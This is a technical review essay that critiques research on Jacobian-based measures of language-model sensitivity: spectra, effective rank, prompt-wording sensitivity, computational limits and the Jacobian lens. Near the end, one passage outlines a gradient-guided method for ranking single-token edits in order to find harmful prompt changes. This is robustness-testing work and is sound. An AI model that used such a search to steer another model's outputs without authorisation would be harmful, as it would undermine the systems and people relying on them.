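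About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, in conjugate pairs, in every model and at every layer. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the layer rotates a change to its input and stretches or shrinks it. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. But almost any large matrix without special structure has mostly complex eigenvalues. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has about √(2 × 4096/π), or 51, real eigenvalues on average, so about 98.8% are complex. The rotations may also be tiny. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i turns a vector by only 0.6 degrees, and the study counted any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above 0.000001 as complex.

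The measures of non-normality are more informative. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. The table gives averages for the early, middle and late layers of each model.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
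| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

A second measure, the Henrici departure, is the share of the Frobenius norm that the eigenvalues do not account for. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.998 for the toy Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). In Llama, it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. The high early value means that these layers map changes in one set of directions to another set and alter their size. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers rotation-dominated, although a pure rotation is a normal matrix and has a departure of 0.

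The paper also tests whether the late layers look symmetric only because of the skip connection, which adds the identity matrix to each layer's Jacobian. With the identity removed, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.2 at every layer. This seems to confirm the explanation, although the paper says the result rules it out. Without the identity, a late layer's Jacobian is still strongly non-normal, and the full Jacobian looks symmetric because the identity makes up more of it in later layers. The ratio of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm without the identity to its norm with the identity fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the model.

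The untrained OLMo serves as a control because it differs from the trained one only in its weights. Training lowered self-alignment in all three groups of layers, most in the middle group. Self-alignment already rose from early to late layers before training, so training strengthened this rise rather than creating it.

The condition number in Llama was around a million in the early layers, 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers, and 100,000 to a million in the late layers. These changes come mainly from the smallest singular values, so they are not evidence of a dramatic change in sensitivity. In every trained model, the largest singular value was comparatively stable across the middle and late layers.

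All these spectra leave out how tokens influence one another. With only one token in the context, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the input. In the earlier example with one number per token, the derivative was 1/n plus a times the variance of the tokens. When n = 1, the variance is zero and the derivative is 1, however large a is. The measurements therefore exclude the variance term, which is what makes the Jacobian of attention unbounded. The omission could be large, because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a small number of pairs of token positions account for most of a layer's sensitivity.

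Averaging Jacobians is another limitation, because the average can have singular values unlike those of the individual Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues found this in four other open-weight models, where they computed exact Jacobians from the middle of the model to the end on 96 real texts.

### The product of all the layers

To follow a change through the whole model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product. They divided each squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values, then took the exponential of the entropy of the resulting fractions. A matrix with seven equal, nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 7.

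In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's 42 layers together had an effective rank of 5.9. Training reduced the effective rank of OLMo's full stack from 326 to about 42, roughly eightfold. The paper reports a reduction of two orders of magnitude, which fits only a comparison with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was 4,006.

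The figure of 436 is probably too low. For Llama, the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no result could have exceeded 512. The fall across the model may therefore be steeper than measured.

An effective rank of 6.7 means that a few directions dominate. It doesn't show that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive to the end, as Fernando and Guitchounts interpret it. A matrix with seven singular values of 1,000 and 4,089 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 7.06, yet it doesn't shrink any change. Like the condition number, effective rank also ignores overall scale. Whether a small change along the dominant directions could alter the next token depends on their singular values and on the margin.

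Fernando and Guitchounts next tested whether the concentration comes from the eigenvalues or from non-normality. The Schur form writes each layer's average Jacobian as Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and N holds the entries above the diagonal. They multiplied N by a factor between 0 and 2 in every layer and recomputed the product. In the toy Jacobian, the only nonzero entry of N is the 10. Removing it leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5 but raises the effective rank from almost exactly 1 to 2.

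| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Changing N barely affected the untrained OLMo. The results for the trained models show that non-normality contributes to the concentration, but the paper's claim that the concentration "largely dissolves" when N is removed seems too strong for Llama. An effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of 4,096, so the eigenvalues and the directions they belong to also matter a great deal.

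Two controls used random matrices. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of N alone does not explain the concentration. (The paper says this control preserved the eigenvalues, but adding a random matrix that is not triangular generally changes them.) The other control kept Λ and N but gave each layer a random Q, which destroys only the alignment between layers and leaves each layer's singular values unchanged. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo, so most of the concentration in OLMo depends on that alignment.

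These experiments altered matrices rather than a working model, so they do not show whether a language model without the non-normal part would be less brittle or could still produce sensible text.

### Agreement between layers

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on a network's sensitivity, reached only if the directions each layer amplifies most line up with those the next layer stretches most. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the top 64 output directions of each layer and the top 64 input directions of the next. The overlap averaged 0.016 in Llama, the level expected by chance, and 0.032 in the trained OLMo. The bound is therefore probably far above the actual sensitivity of these models.

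In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found much stronger agreement, but on a different measure. Using more than 30 language models on real prompts, and leaving out the skip connections, they tested whether the top singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian also come close to diagonalising another's. If they do, the two layers stretch similar input directions into similar output directions. They call this coupling.

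Two layers can be perfectly coupled even if what the second adds doesn't depend on what the first added. Suppose every layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and adds the result to the second. The layers are identical, so they are perfectly coupled, but what each one adds doesn't depend on the second coordinate. After 32 layers, a change in the first coordinate has grown about 320-fold. If each layer instead added the result back to the first coordinate, the coupling would be just as strong, but the change would grow by a factor of 11³², or about 2 × 10³³.

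Across the models, coupling accounted for about 80% of the variance in average benchmark scores and correlated with them more strongly than parameter count, depth or embedding size did. It also grew during the training of two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, coupling accounted for 93% of the variance in accuracy, but the data points came from successive stages of three training runs, where almost anything that grows during training would correlate with accuracy.

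The benchmark scores measure behaviour only on unaltered questions. Coupling compares directions without measuring how strongly a layer stretches them, so it could be high in both robust and brittle models.

### Which components amplify a change

Jaca and colleagues measured the components of each layer separately in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. They repeated the Jacobian measurements on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and got qualitatively the same results.

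The feed-forward blocks amplified changes. Their spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and their mean squared stretch in a random direction was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both rose towards the end of the model. Jaca and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the mean squared stretch from the sizes of the weight matrices and the average activations, without computing a Jacobian. The formula ignores correlations between hidden units, but its estimates followed the exact values closely except in the two layers where outlier tokens inflated the average.

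For attention, they used the Jacobian of the whole sequence, which includes the influence of tokens on one another. Its spectral norm was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as √N, where N is the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues found slower growth with real text, closer to the fourth root of N.

A change in the input alters both the attention weights and the vectors they average. Jaca and colleagues attribute the amplification to the altered weights, arguing that averaging cannot stretch a change beyond the norm of the value and output matrices. This is correct for one output token but not for the whole sequence, because many tokens can average in the same altered vector. If each of 1,000 tokens gives half of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, a change of length 1 in the first token changes every output by at least 0.5 before the value matrix acts. The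 combined change is about 16, and for N tokens it grows as √N even if the attention weights stay fixed.

Such a pattern is consistent with the attention entropies they report, which are between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum, with 0.6 for the last token in the example. The √N growth could therefore come from either effect or both.

Jaca and colleagues say that normalisation counteracts this stretching. Their model's normalisation divides each token's vector by S, the root mean square of its entries. The Jacobian of this step is P/S, where P removes the part of a change that points along the vector itself. But this Jacobian shrinks changes only when S is above 1, and it amplifies almost every change when S is below 1. P removes one of 1,536 directions, which need not be the one that earlier blocks stretched most. Dividing by S also scales the vector itself, so the change stays about the same size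 relative to the vector.

Jaca and colleagues then moved a single token's vector by small, finite distances and followed the effect through whole layers. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size scaled as the initial distance to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change doubled the effect, as the Jacobian predicts. For the smallest changes, 16-bit rounding error hid this relationship.

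This is good evidence that the first-order expansion describes an entire language model for very small changes. Jaca and colleagues studied text using changes that nobody could make by typing. They chose lengths of 0.00035 or 0.0004, just large enough to avoid the effects of rounding.

### From a small change to a different text

The same changes did eventually affect the model's output. Jaca and colleagues always selected the most probable token, so runs without a perturbation would produce identical text. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same words, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the distance jumped because the runs were now continuing different texts.

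They describe this as a signature of chaos, but exponential curves generally fitted the growth poorly, and they acknowledge that the jumps prevent a reliable overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. A near-tie between two tokens would be enough to cause a jump. If the top two logits differ by 0.0001, shifting the gap by slightly more than that selects the other token, even in a model that amplifies nothing. How soon two runs diverge therefore depends on both the Jacobian and how often near-ties occur. Jaca and colleagues measured sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first difference, which records behaviour directly but cannot separate these two causes.

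They also limited how many previous tokens each token could attend to. The runs never diverged with a window of one token, diverged almost immediately with very small windows, never diverged with intermediate ones, and diverged after a delay with large ones. They suggest that with intermediate windows, the altered prompt drops out of the window before it can change a token. Attention clearly carries the disturbance forward, since nothing else in the model connects positions. But information can travel one window further with each of the 28 layers, so the prompt's influence lasts longer than a single window. Narrowing the window also changes the text, and therefore the near-ties.

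Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, assumed the opposite, that reasoning dampens disturbances. They treat each reasoning step as a map from the previous state h and the prompt x to a new state. The map multiplies differences in h by at most γ, which is below 1, and differences in x by at most C. If the prompt changes by δ, the final state changes by at most C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), however many steps the model takes.

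Choosing a token is discontinuous, so no finite γ can hold for steps in which the written text changes. Wang and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of an altered prompt, but their assumptions imply that the bound rises with the number of steps. The original and altered prompts both start from h = 0, so after one step their states differ by at most C‖δ‖. With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is ‖δ‖ after one step and 1.5‖δ‖ after two, and it approaches 2‖δ‖ as steps are added.

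Their behavioural measurements do not depend on the theory. They gave four models the same questions with different prompts and calculated how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. On mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B had 14% accuracy and a variation of 0.475, while Qwen3 8B had 77% and 0.097. The more accurate models' answers varied less, partly because a model that is nearly always right must give nearly the same answers each time.

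### Prompt wording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied first-order analysis to changes that users actually make. They compared different wordings of the same question in 11 models from four families, with up to 4 billion parameters. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and p is the probability of the correct answer token, their bound is

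|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Liu and Chu evaluated it with 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient was smaller in the later layers than in the early ones, but the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of the two increased with depth in all the models. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas image classifiers pull images of the same class together.

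The two distances are not comparable. The vectors from the image classifier, a ResNet, were all scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Aubry and colleagues found that the length of hidden vectors grows roughly exponentially with depth in most language models, which would increase the distance between two prompts' vectors even if the angle between them stayed the same.

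The inequality can also fail as an upper bound, because Liu and Chu drop the higher-order terms before deriving it. Those terms are negligible only if the two states are close, and similar meaning does not ensure that. Suppose a model with two possible answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.999, and another wording lowers this to 0.001. The gap between the logits falls by 13.8. The derivative of log p with respect to the gap is initially 0.001, so the bound is 0.014, but log p falls by 6.9. A valid bound would need the largest gradient anywhere between the two states, as in the margin certificate. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

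They then compared the bound, averaged over layers, with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model's answer switches between right and wrong when the template changes. Within each family, models with a higher bound had a higher score. This is the most direct link in these studies between a derivative and language model behaviour, but each family has only two or three models. Larger models might have both lower bounds and steadier answers for unrelated reasons. The correlation also does not show that the bound can rank models from different families.

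To test causation, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state of one prompt with that of another partway through the model. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability between two wordings was 2.49, about a twelvefold difference in probability. Swapping the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. However, a later swap copies more of the second prompt's computation, so the difference should shrink in almost any network. The experiment confirms that hidden states carry the effect of the wording but does not test the formula.

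Typing errors moved the hidden states further than formatting errors in most cases, and paraphrases moved them least. A larger shift does not necessarily change the model's answer. According to the paper's main text, reordering tokens moves the states further than replacing them, but the appendix gives the opposite result.

Some of the measured sensitivity may also be reasonable, because several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others stop after the options. A model could sensibly begin its reply to the second kind with a word, which would lower the probability of the correct letter even if the model could answer the question correctly.

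In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless input changes, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different layouts, affect Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They argue that a small Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness, because such changes can shift a model's average output. This cannot be right for a true Lipschitz constant γ. If none of n inputs changes by more than c, the average output shifts by at most γc√n, so a small enough γ guarantees a small shift.

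The argument does apply to a Jacobian measured at a single prompt. If the changes δ average to zero, so does Jδ, and the first-order expansion predicts no average shift. Zhou and colleagues found average shifts in a large share of a language model's features. Either the real changes did not average to zero, or the curvature that the Jacobian does not capture was important.

The simplest form of their remedy subtracts a constant from each logit. On one classification task, a suitable constant made the model more accurate on altered prompts. This moves the decision threshold but does not change any derivative, so the model became more robust while its Jacobian stayed the same.

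## Why the measures are hard to scale, and what the shortcuts lose

Researchers mostly measure language models one layer or one token at a time, because the Jacobian for a whole text is enormous and quadruples in size when the text doubles in length. Jaca and colleagues worked with contexts of 3,096 tokens and a model that represents each token with 1,536 numbers. Each layer's input and output therefore contain about 4.76 million numbers each, and the layer's Jacobian has about 2.3 × 10¹³ entries, which take up 90 TB at 32 bits each. Nearly half of the entries are zero, because a token cannot influence earlier ones, but the rest still need about 45 TB, hundreds of times the memory of a large GPU.

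### What matrix-free methods can reach

Power iteration and Lanczos need to store only vectors, and a vector covering all 3,096 tokens takes up 19 MB. But they find only a few of the largest singular values, for one text at a time. Jaca and colleagues ran 50 steps for each attention block, which required 100 products with J or Jᵀ and yielded one singular value out of 4.76 million.

The smallest singular values are much harder to find. One can run power iteration on σ₁²I − JᵀJ, whose largest eigenvalue corresponds to the smallest singular value of J. If the condition number of J is a million, as in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest eigenvalues of σ₁²I − JᵀJ may differ by only about one part in 10¹². Separating them would take on the order of 10¹² steps, and 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent the difference. The alternative is to solve equations of the form Jw = b repeatedly, which is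 also slow when J is badly conditioned.

The determinant depends on every singular value. A series of traces can estimate it from matrix-vector products alone, but the series converges only if all the eigenvalues of J − I are below one in magnitude, and training a language model does not ensure this.

Causal attention makes the Jacobian block triangular, so its determinant is the product of the determinants of 3,096 smaller blocks. Each block describes one token's effect on itself and has only 1,536 rows, so computing all the determinants would be slow but possible. However, like the eigenvalues, the determinant leaves out all influence between tokens.

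### Memory, software and precision

Computing even a single product with J can exhaust memory on a long text. Ordinary attention code stores a table of weights for every head, with one entry for each pair of tokens. For 3,096 tokens, a table takes 38 MB at 32 bits, so a model with 28 layers of 12 heads needs about 13 GB for the tables alone. For 100,000 tokens, one table would take 40 GB.

Fused attention kernels avoid storing the tables by processing them in small tiles and recomputing the tiles during the backward pass. Their backward pass is usually hand-written code that the software cannot differentiate again, which rules out computing Jv by differentiating twice. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), which studies linear approximations to parts of a language model, uses that method, so it had to use ordinary attention code at 32 bits. Forward mode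 can compute Jv instead, but only if the kernel has a forward-mode rule. The product uᵀJ needs only one backward pass, so fused kernels still allow random-projection estimates of the Frobenius norm, but power iteration also needs Jv.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) illustrates the practical limits. The paper uses a modified Jacobian, described below, with one square matrix for each input token. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B took about 10 seconds on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The paper also reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit arithmetic on a 40 GB GPU, which is puzzling because the weights alone would fill more than 110 GB. With Lanczos iteration on Gemma 3 4B, Golden could compute the top 16 singular vectors for texts of up to 100 tokens. The longest text tested on an 80 GB GPU had just over 400 tokens, about a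 page, and for that text Golden computed only the top singular vector for each token.

Higher precision makes the memory problem worse. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, 32 GB at 32 bits and 64 GB at 64 bits. But at 16 bits, small perturbations disappear into rounding error, as Jaca and colleagues found. The floor they measured was for FP16. Many models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, whose neighbouring values are eight times further apart, which makes finite differences even less reliable.

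Converting the model to 32-bit precision solves the numerical problem but slightly changes the function. A network that rounds its activations is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Differentiation software ignores the rounding and returns the slope of the underlying smooth function. That slope is usually more useful, but it does not show whether rounding could change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first in the lower-precision model people use.

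In a mixture-of-experts model, a very small change in the input can make a layer's output jump. A router scores many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. The Jacobian treats that choice as fixed. If experts A and B are tied for the last slot and the one chosen gets a weight of 0.3, an arbitrarily small change in the token can shift the layer's output by 0.3 times the difference between A's and B's outputs. A rectified unit that switches on or off changes only the slope abruptly, not the output. Because of these jumps, the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the Jacobians on either side of a jump do not measure it.

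### One layer or one token at a time

The simplest shortcut is to compute a smaller matrix. Fernando and Guitchounts passed only the last token's state through each layer, which reduces the Jacobian of a Llama 3.1 8B layer to 67 MB but removes attention between tokens. An alternative is to keep the other tokens in place and differentiate one token's output with respect to its own input. That matrix is just as small, and it includes how the token's attention over the real text shifts as its input changes.

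The spectral norm of each token's block still misses the effect of changing several tokens at once. Suppose the output depends on each of 3,096 tokens through a block with a spectral norm of 1, and all the blocks stretch their inputs most towards the same output direction. Changing one token by a length of 1 moves the output by at most 1. A change with the same total Euclidean length, spread evenly over all the tokens, can move it by √3096, or about 56.

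Single-token matrices also cannot be combined into the Jacobian of the whole model. In a 32-layer model with one number per token, for example, suppose each layer only adds half of the first token's number to the last token's. Multiplying the single-token derivatives for the last position gives 1, which suggests that the model is stable. But the first token's influence on the last, which these derivatives omit, grows by 0.5 at every layer and reaches 16.

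The product of the layers' spectral norms is still a valid bound if each norm covers the whole sequence, but with a norm of 3 per layer it reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ after 32 layers.

### Freezing part of the computation

Another shortcut keeps all the tokens but drops part of the derivative. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026), a paper on computing Jᵀv from information available at each layer, describes a version for attention that treats the attention weights as constants. The Jacobian of a head then reduces to those weights combined with the value matrix. This omits the derivative of the attention weights, which is dense and depends on the data.

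Freezing the attention weights can omit almost all of the derivative. In the earlier example with one number per token, the derivative of attention for the tokens 0, 10 and −10 was 1/3 plus the variance of the tokens, or 67. Freezing the attention weights leaves only the 1/3, which is about 200 times too small. It can also overestimate the derivative. If the query and key weights multiply the variance by −0.005 instead of 1, the two terms cancel and the true derivative is zero, but the frozen derivative is still 1/3.

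Golden freezes more than the attention weights. Many operations in a language model have the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. The Swish activation function, for example, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, and attention multiplies the value vectors by weights that depend on the tokens. Golden tells the software to hold every A(x) at its current value and then differentiates. The result is the detached Jacobian, a matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token, and together these matrices reproduce the output y from the token embeddings xᵢ:

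y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

This accuracy follows from the construction and has no bearing on sensitivity. At x = −3, sigmoid(x) is 0.047, so Swish returns −0.142. The detached derivative is also 0.047, and multiplying it by −3 reproduces the output exactly. The true derivative is −0.088, so raising x slightly lowers the output, whereas the positive detached derivative implies that the output would rise. Multiplying the true derivative by −3 gives 0.26 instead of the output, but a derivative does not have to reproduce the output in this way. Golden found that the ordinary Jacobian also fails to reconstruct the language models' outputs, but that failure does not make it a worse measure of sensitivity.

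Normalisation shows the same problem. Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero. The detached Jacobian, however, predicts that the result will double.

In a network made only of ReLU units and layers without biases, the detached and ordinary Jacobians are the same, because each unit multiplies its input by a factor of 0 or 1 that stays constant until the unit switches. That matrix both reproduces the network's output when multiplied by the input and measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Golden's method produces a matrix that reproduces a transformer's output but does not measure its sensitivity.

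Many different matrices can turn one input into one output. For a single token x with output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² does this exactly with only one non-zero singular value, so a low rank needs careful interpretation. Golden measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, over 100 short phrases. For the first token, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. These values suggest that one direction dominates the reconstruction, but not that changes in other directions would leave the model's output unchanged.

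The detached Jacobian is better suited to interpreting a prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its leading singular vectors in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input where it is computed and changes drastically a short distance away.

### The Jacobian lens

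Averaging over many texts produces a single matrix that one can compute once and reuse. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such an average to find out which words a model is disposed to say. They call it the Jacobian lens. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

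where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns its last hidden vector into a logit for every token. The lens thus replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map and returns a ranked list of words.

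When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at a range of layers, even though the model was not writing about fruit. Averaging across prompts is essential because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with its particular use of that concept in that prompt. The average is meant to isolate the general tendency.

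Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found affect the model's output. They split the vector for each concept into a part built from a few lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They prompted the model to think of a sport, for example, and swapped its choice for another in the hidden state. The new choice was among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials when they swapped only the lens part, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

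This is good evidence that derivatives can identify directions that matter even for large internal changes. It does not make the lens a measure of robustness, and Gurnee and colleagues do not present it as one. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses a lens averaged over 100 prompts to compare how models recognise danger, points out that the matrix does not depend on the example it is later used to read. Every prompt therefore has the same J_ℓ and singular values, so the lens cannot distinguish a prompt on which the model is fragile from one on which it is stable.

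Averaging Jacobians across prompts can also hide sensitivity. The spectral norm of the average Jacobian is at most the average of the individual spectral norms, and it may be far smaller. If a logit's derivative in one direction is 10 for half of the prompts and -10 for the other half, the average derivative in that direction is zero.

### What the average favours

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging. They consider the responses to a change in direction v at the next H tokens, over many contexts, and define three quantities:

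- a(v) is the average length of the individual responses.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, is the fraction of that length that remains, on average, after the responses at different later tokens within one context are averaged together.
- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

The intermediate terms cancel when the three are multiplied, which leaves the length of the average response. The largest singular value of the averaged Jacobian is therefore

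σ₁ = max over v of ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v).

Suppose a direction has an average response of 10, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.6. The averaged matrix stretches it by a factor of 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. It stretches a second direction, with an average response of only 4 but perfect coherence, by a factor of 4, so the second direction ranks higher. Someone looking for weaknesses would want the first direction, because it typically moves the output 2.5 times as far.

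Averaging can also change the whole spectrum. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with matrices that have the same singular vectors and the same set of singular values, but with the values randomly assigned to the vectors. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, each matrix has a condition number of 100. As more matrices are averaged, all three singular values of the average approach 3.7, the mean of the original three, and its condition number approaches 1. The average then understates the greatest stretch by a factor of 2.7 and gives no indication that each matrix has a nearly flat direction.

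Their comparison of real models used 768 Jacobians for each of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. Each matrix describes how a change at one token affects the last block's output at the next token. The texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes, each cut to 57 tokens. The average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones in two-dimensional projections of the top 100 singular values and of their singular vectors. The projections do not show by what factor the average Jacobian's spectral norm is too low. The test also covers only one lag, so it leaves out any further cancellation between later tokens.

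Ostrow and colleagues tested the lens's bias toward coherent responses in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Hidden variables moved around rings at different speeds, and the model had to track them to predict the next token. In theory, if a variable's influence is multiplied by 0.8 at each token, the lens gives a variable that reverses at every token a ninth of the weight of one that stays still, even though the individual responses are equally strong. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run at the input, and in all but one between the two layers. They acknowledge that these were toy models. They also propose variants of the lens that give the responses at successive tokens different phases before averaging, which picks out the fast-changing variables instead.

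For robustness, averaging JᵀJ would be better than averaging J. The quantity vᵀ(JᵀJ)v is the squared length of Jv, which is never negative, so responses in opposite directions cannot cancel. The top eigenvector of the averaged JᵀJ is the direction with the largest mean squared stretch. Khrulkov and Oseledets did essentially this for images by stacking the Jacobians of a whole batch. The averaged matrix would be no larger than the lens, but it would still describe a collection of texts rather than any particular one.

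### From embedding changes to edits of text

These matrices describe very small changes to vectors, whereas people change a prompt by editing its text. Jaca and colleagues perturbed embeddings by about 0.0004 because this let them control the size of the change. If the embeddings of two tokens were a distance of 1 apart, replacing one token with the other would be a change 2,500 times as large. The relative error of the first-order expansion grows roughly in proportion to the distance at first, so an error of 0.1% at 0.0004 would become 250% at 1 if the trend continued. Pixel values also change in steps, but a step of 1/255 is small enough for the expansion to remain useful for many images.

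Golden argues that the neighbourhood of an embedding matters less in language models because real inputs sample the space only at separate points. This is a fair objection to treating a spectral norm as a measure of what users can do, but it applies equally to the detached Jacobian, which describes one of those points and gives no information about the others.

A certificate could in principle cover the replacement of one embedding with another if its bound holds along the whole line between them. With a logit margin of 2 and embeddings a distance of 1 apart, this would require the Lipschitz constant from embeddings to logits to be below 1.4. In the earlier example, the bound of Castin and colleagues for a single attention head was about 84,000.

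Derivatives are more useful for choosing which edits to try. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 128 million single-token replacements, too many to run through a large model. One backward pass gives the gradient g of a logit gap with respect to the embedding at each position. The score g · (e_b − e_a) estimates how much replacing token a with token b changes the gap, and scoring every replacement takes little more than multiplying the gradients by the embedding table. The tester then runs the model only on the edits with the best scores. A poor approximation wastes some trials and misses some harmful edits, but it does not produce a false result, because the tester judges each edit tried by the model's actual answer.

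Insertions and deletions do not fit into this scheme because they change the number of tokens, so there is no difference vector δ to multiply by J. A typing error can have the same effect if it splits a familiar word into several tokens and shifts everything after it. Measuring such an edit requires running the model on the new text, which takes one forward pass. A single spectral norm at 50 steps requires 100 products, and the same compute would be enough to test at least 100 real edits.
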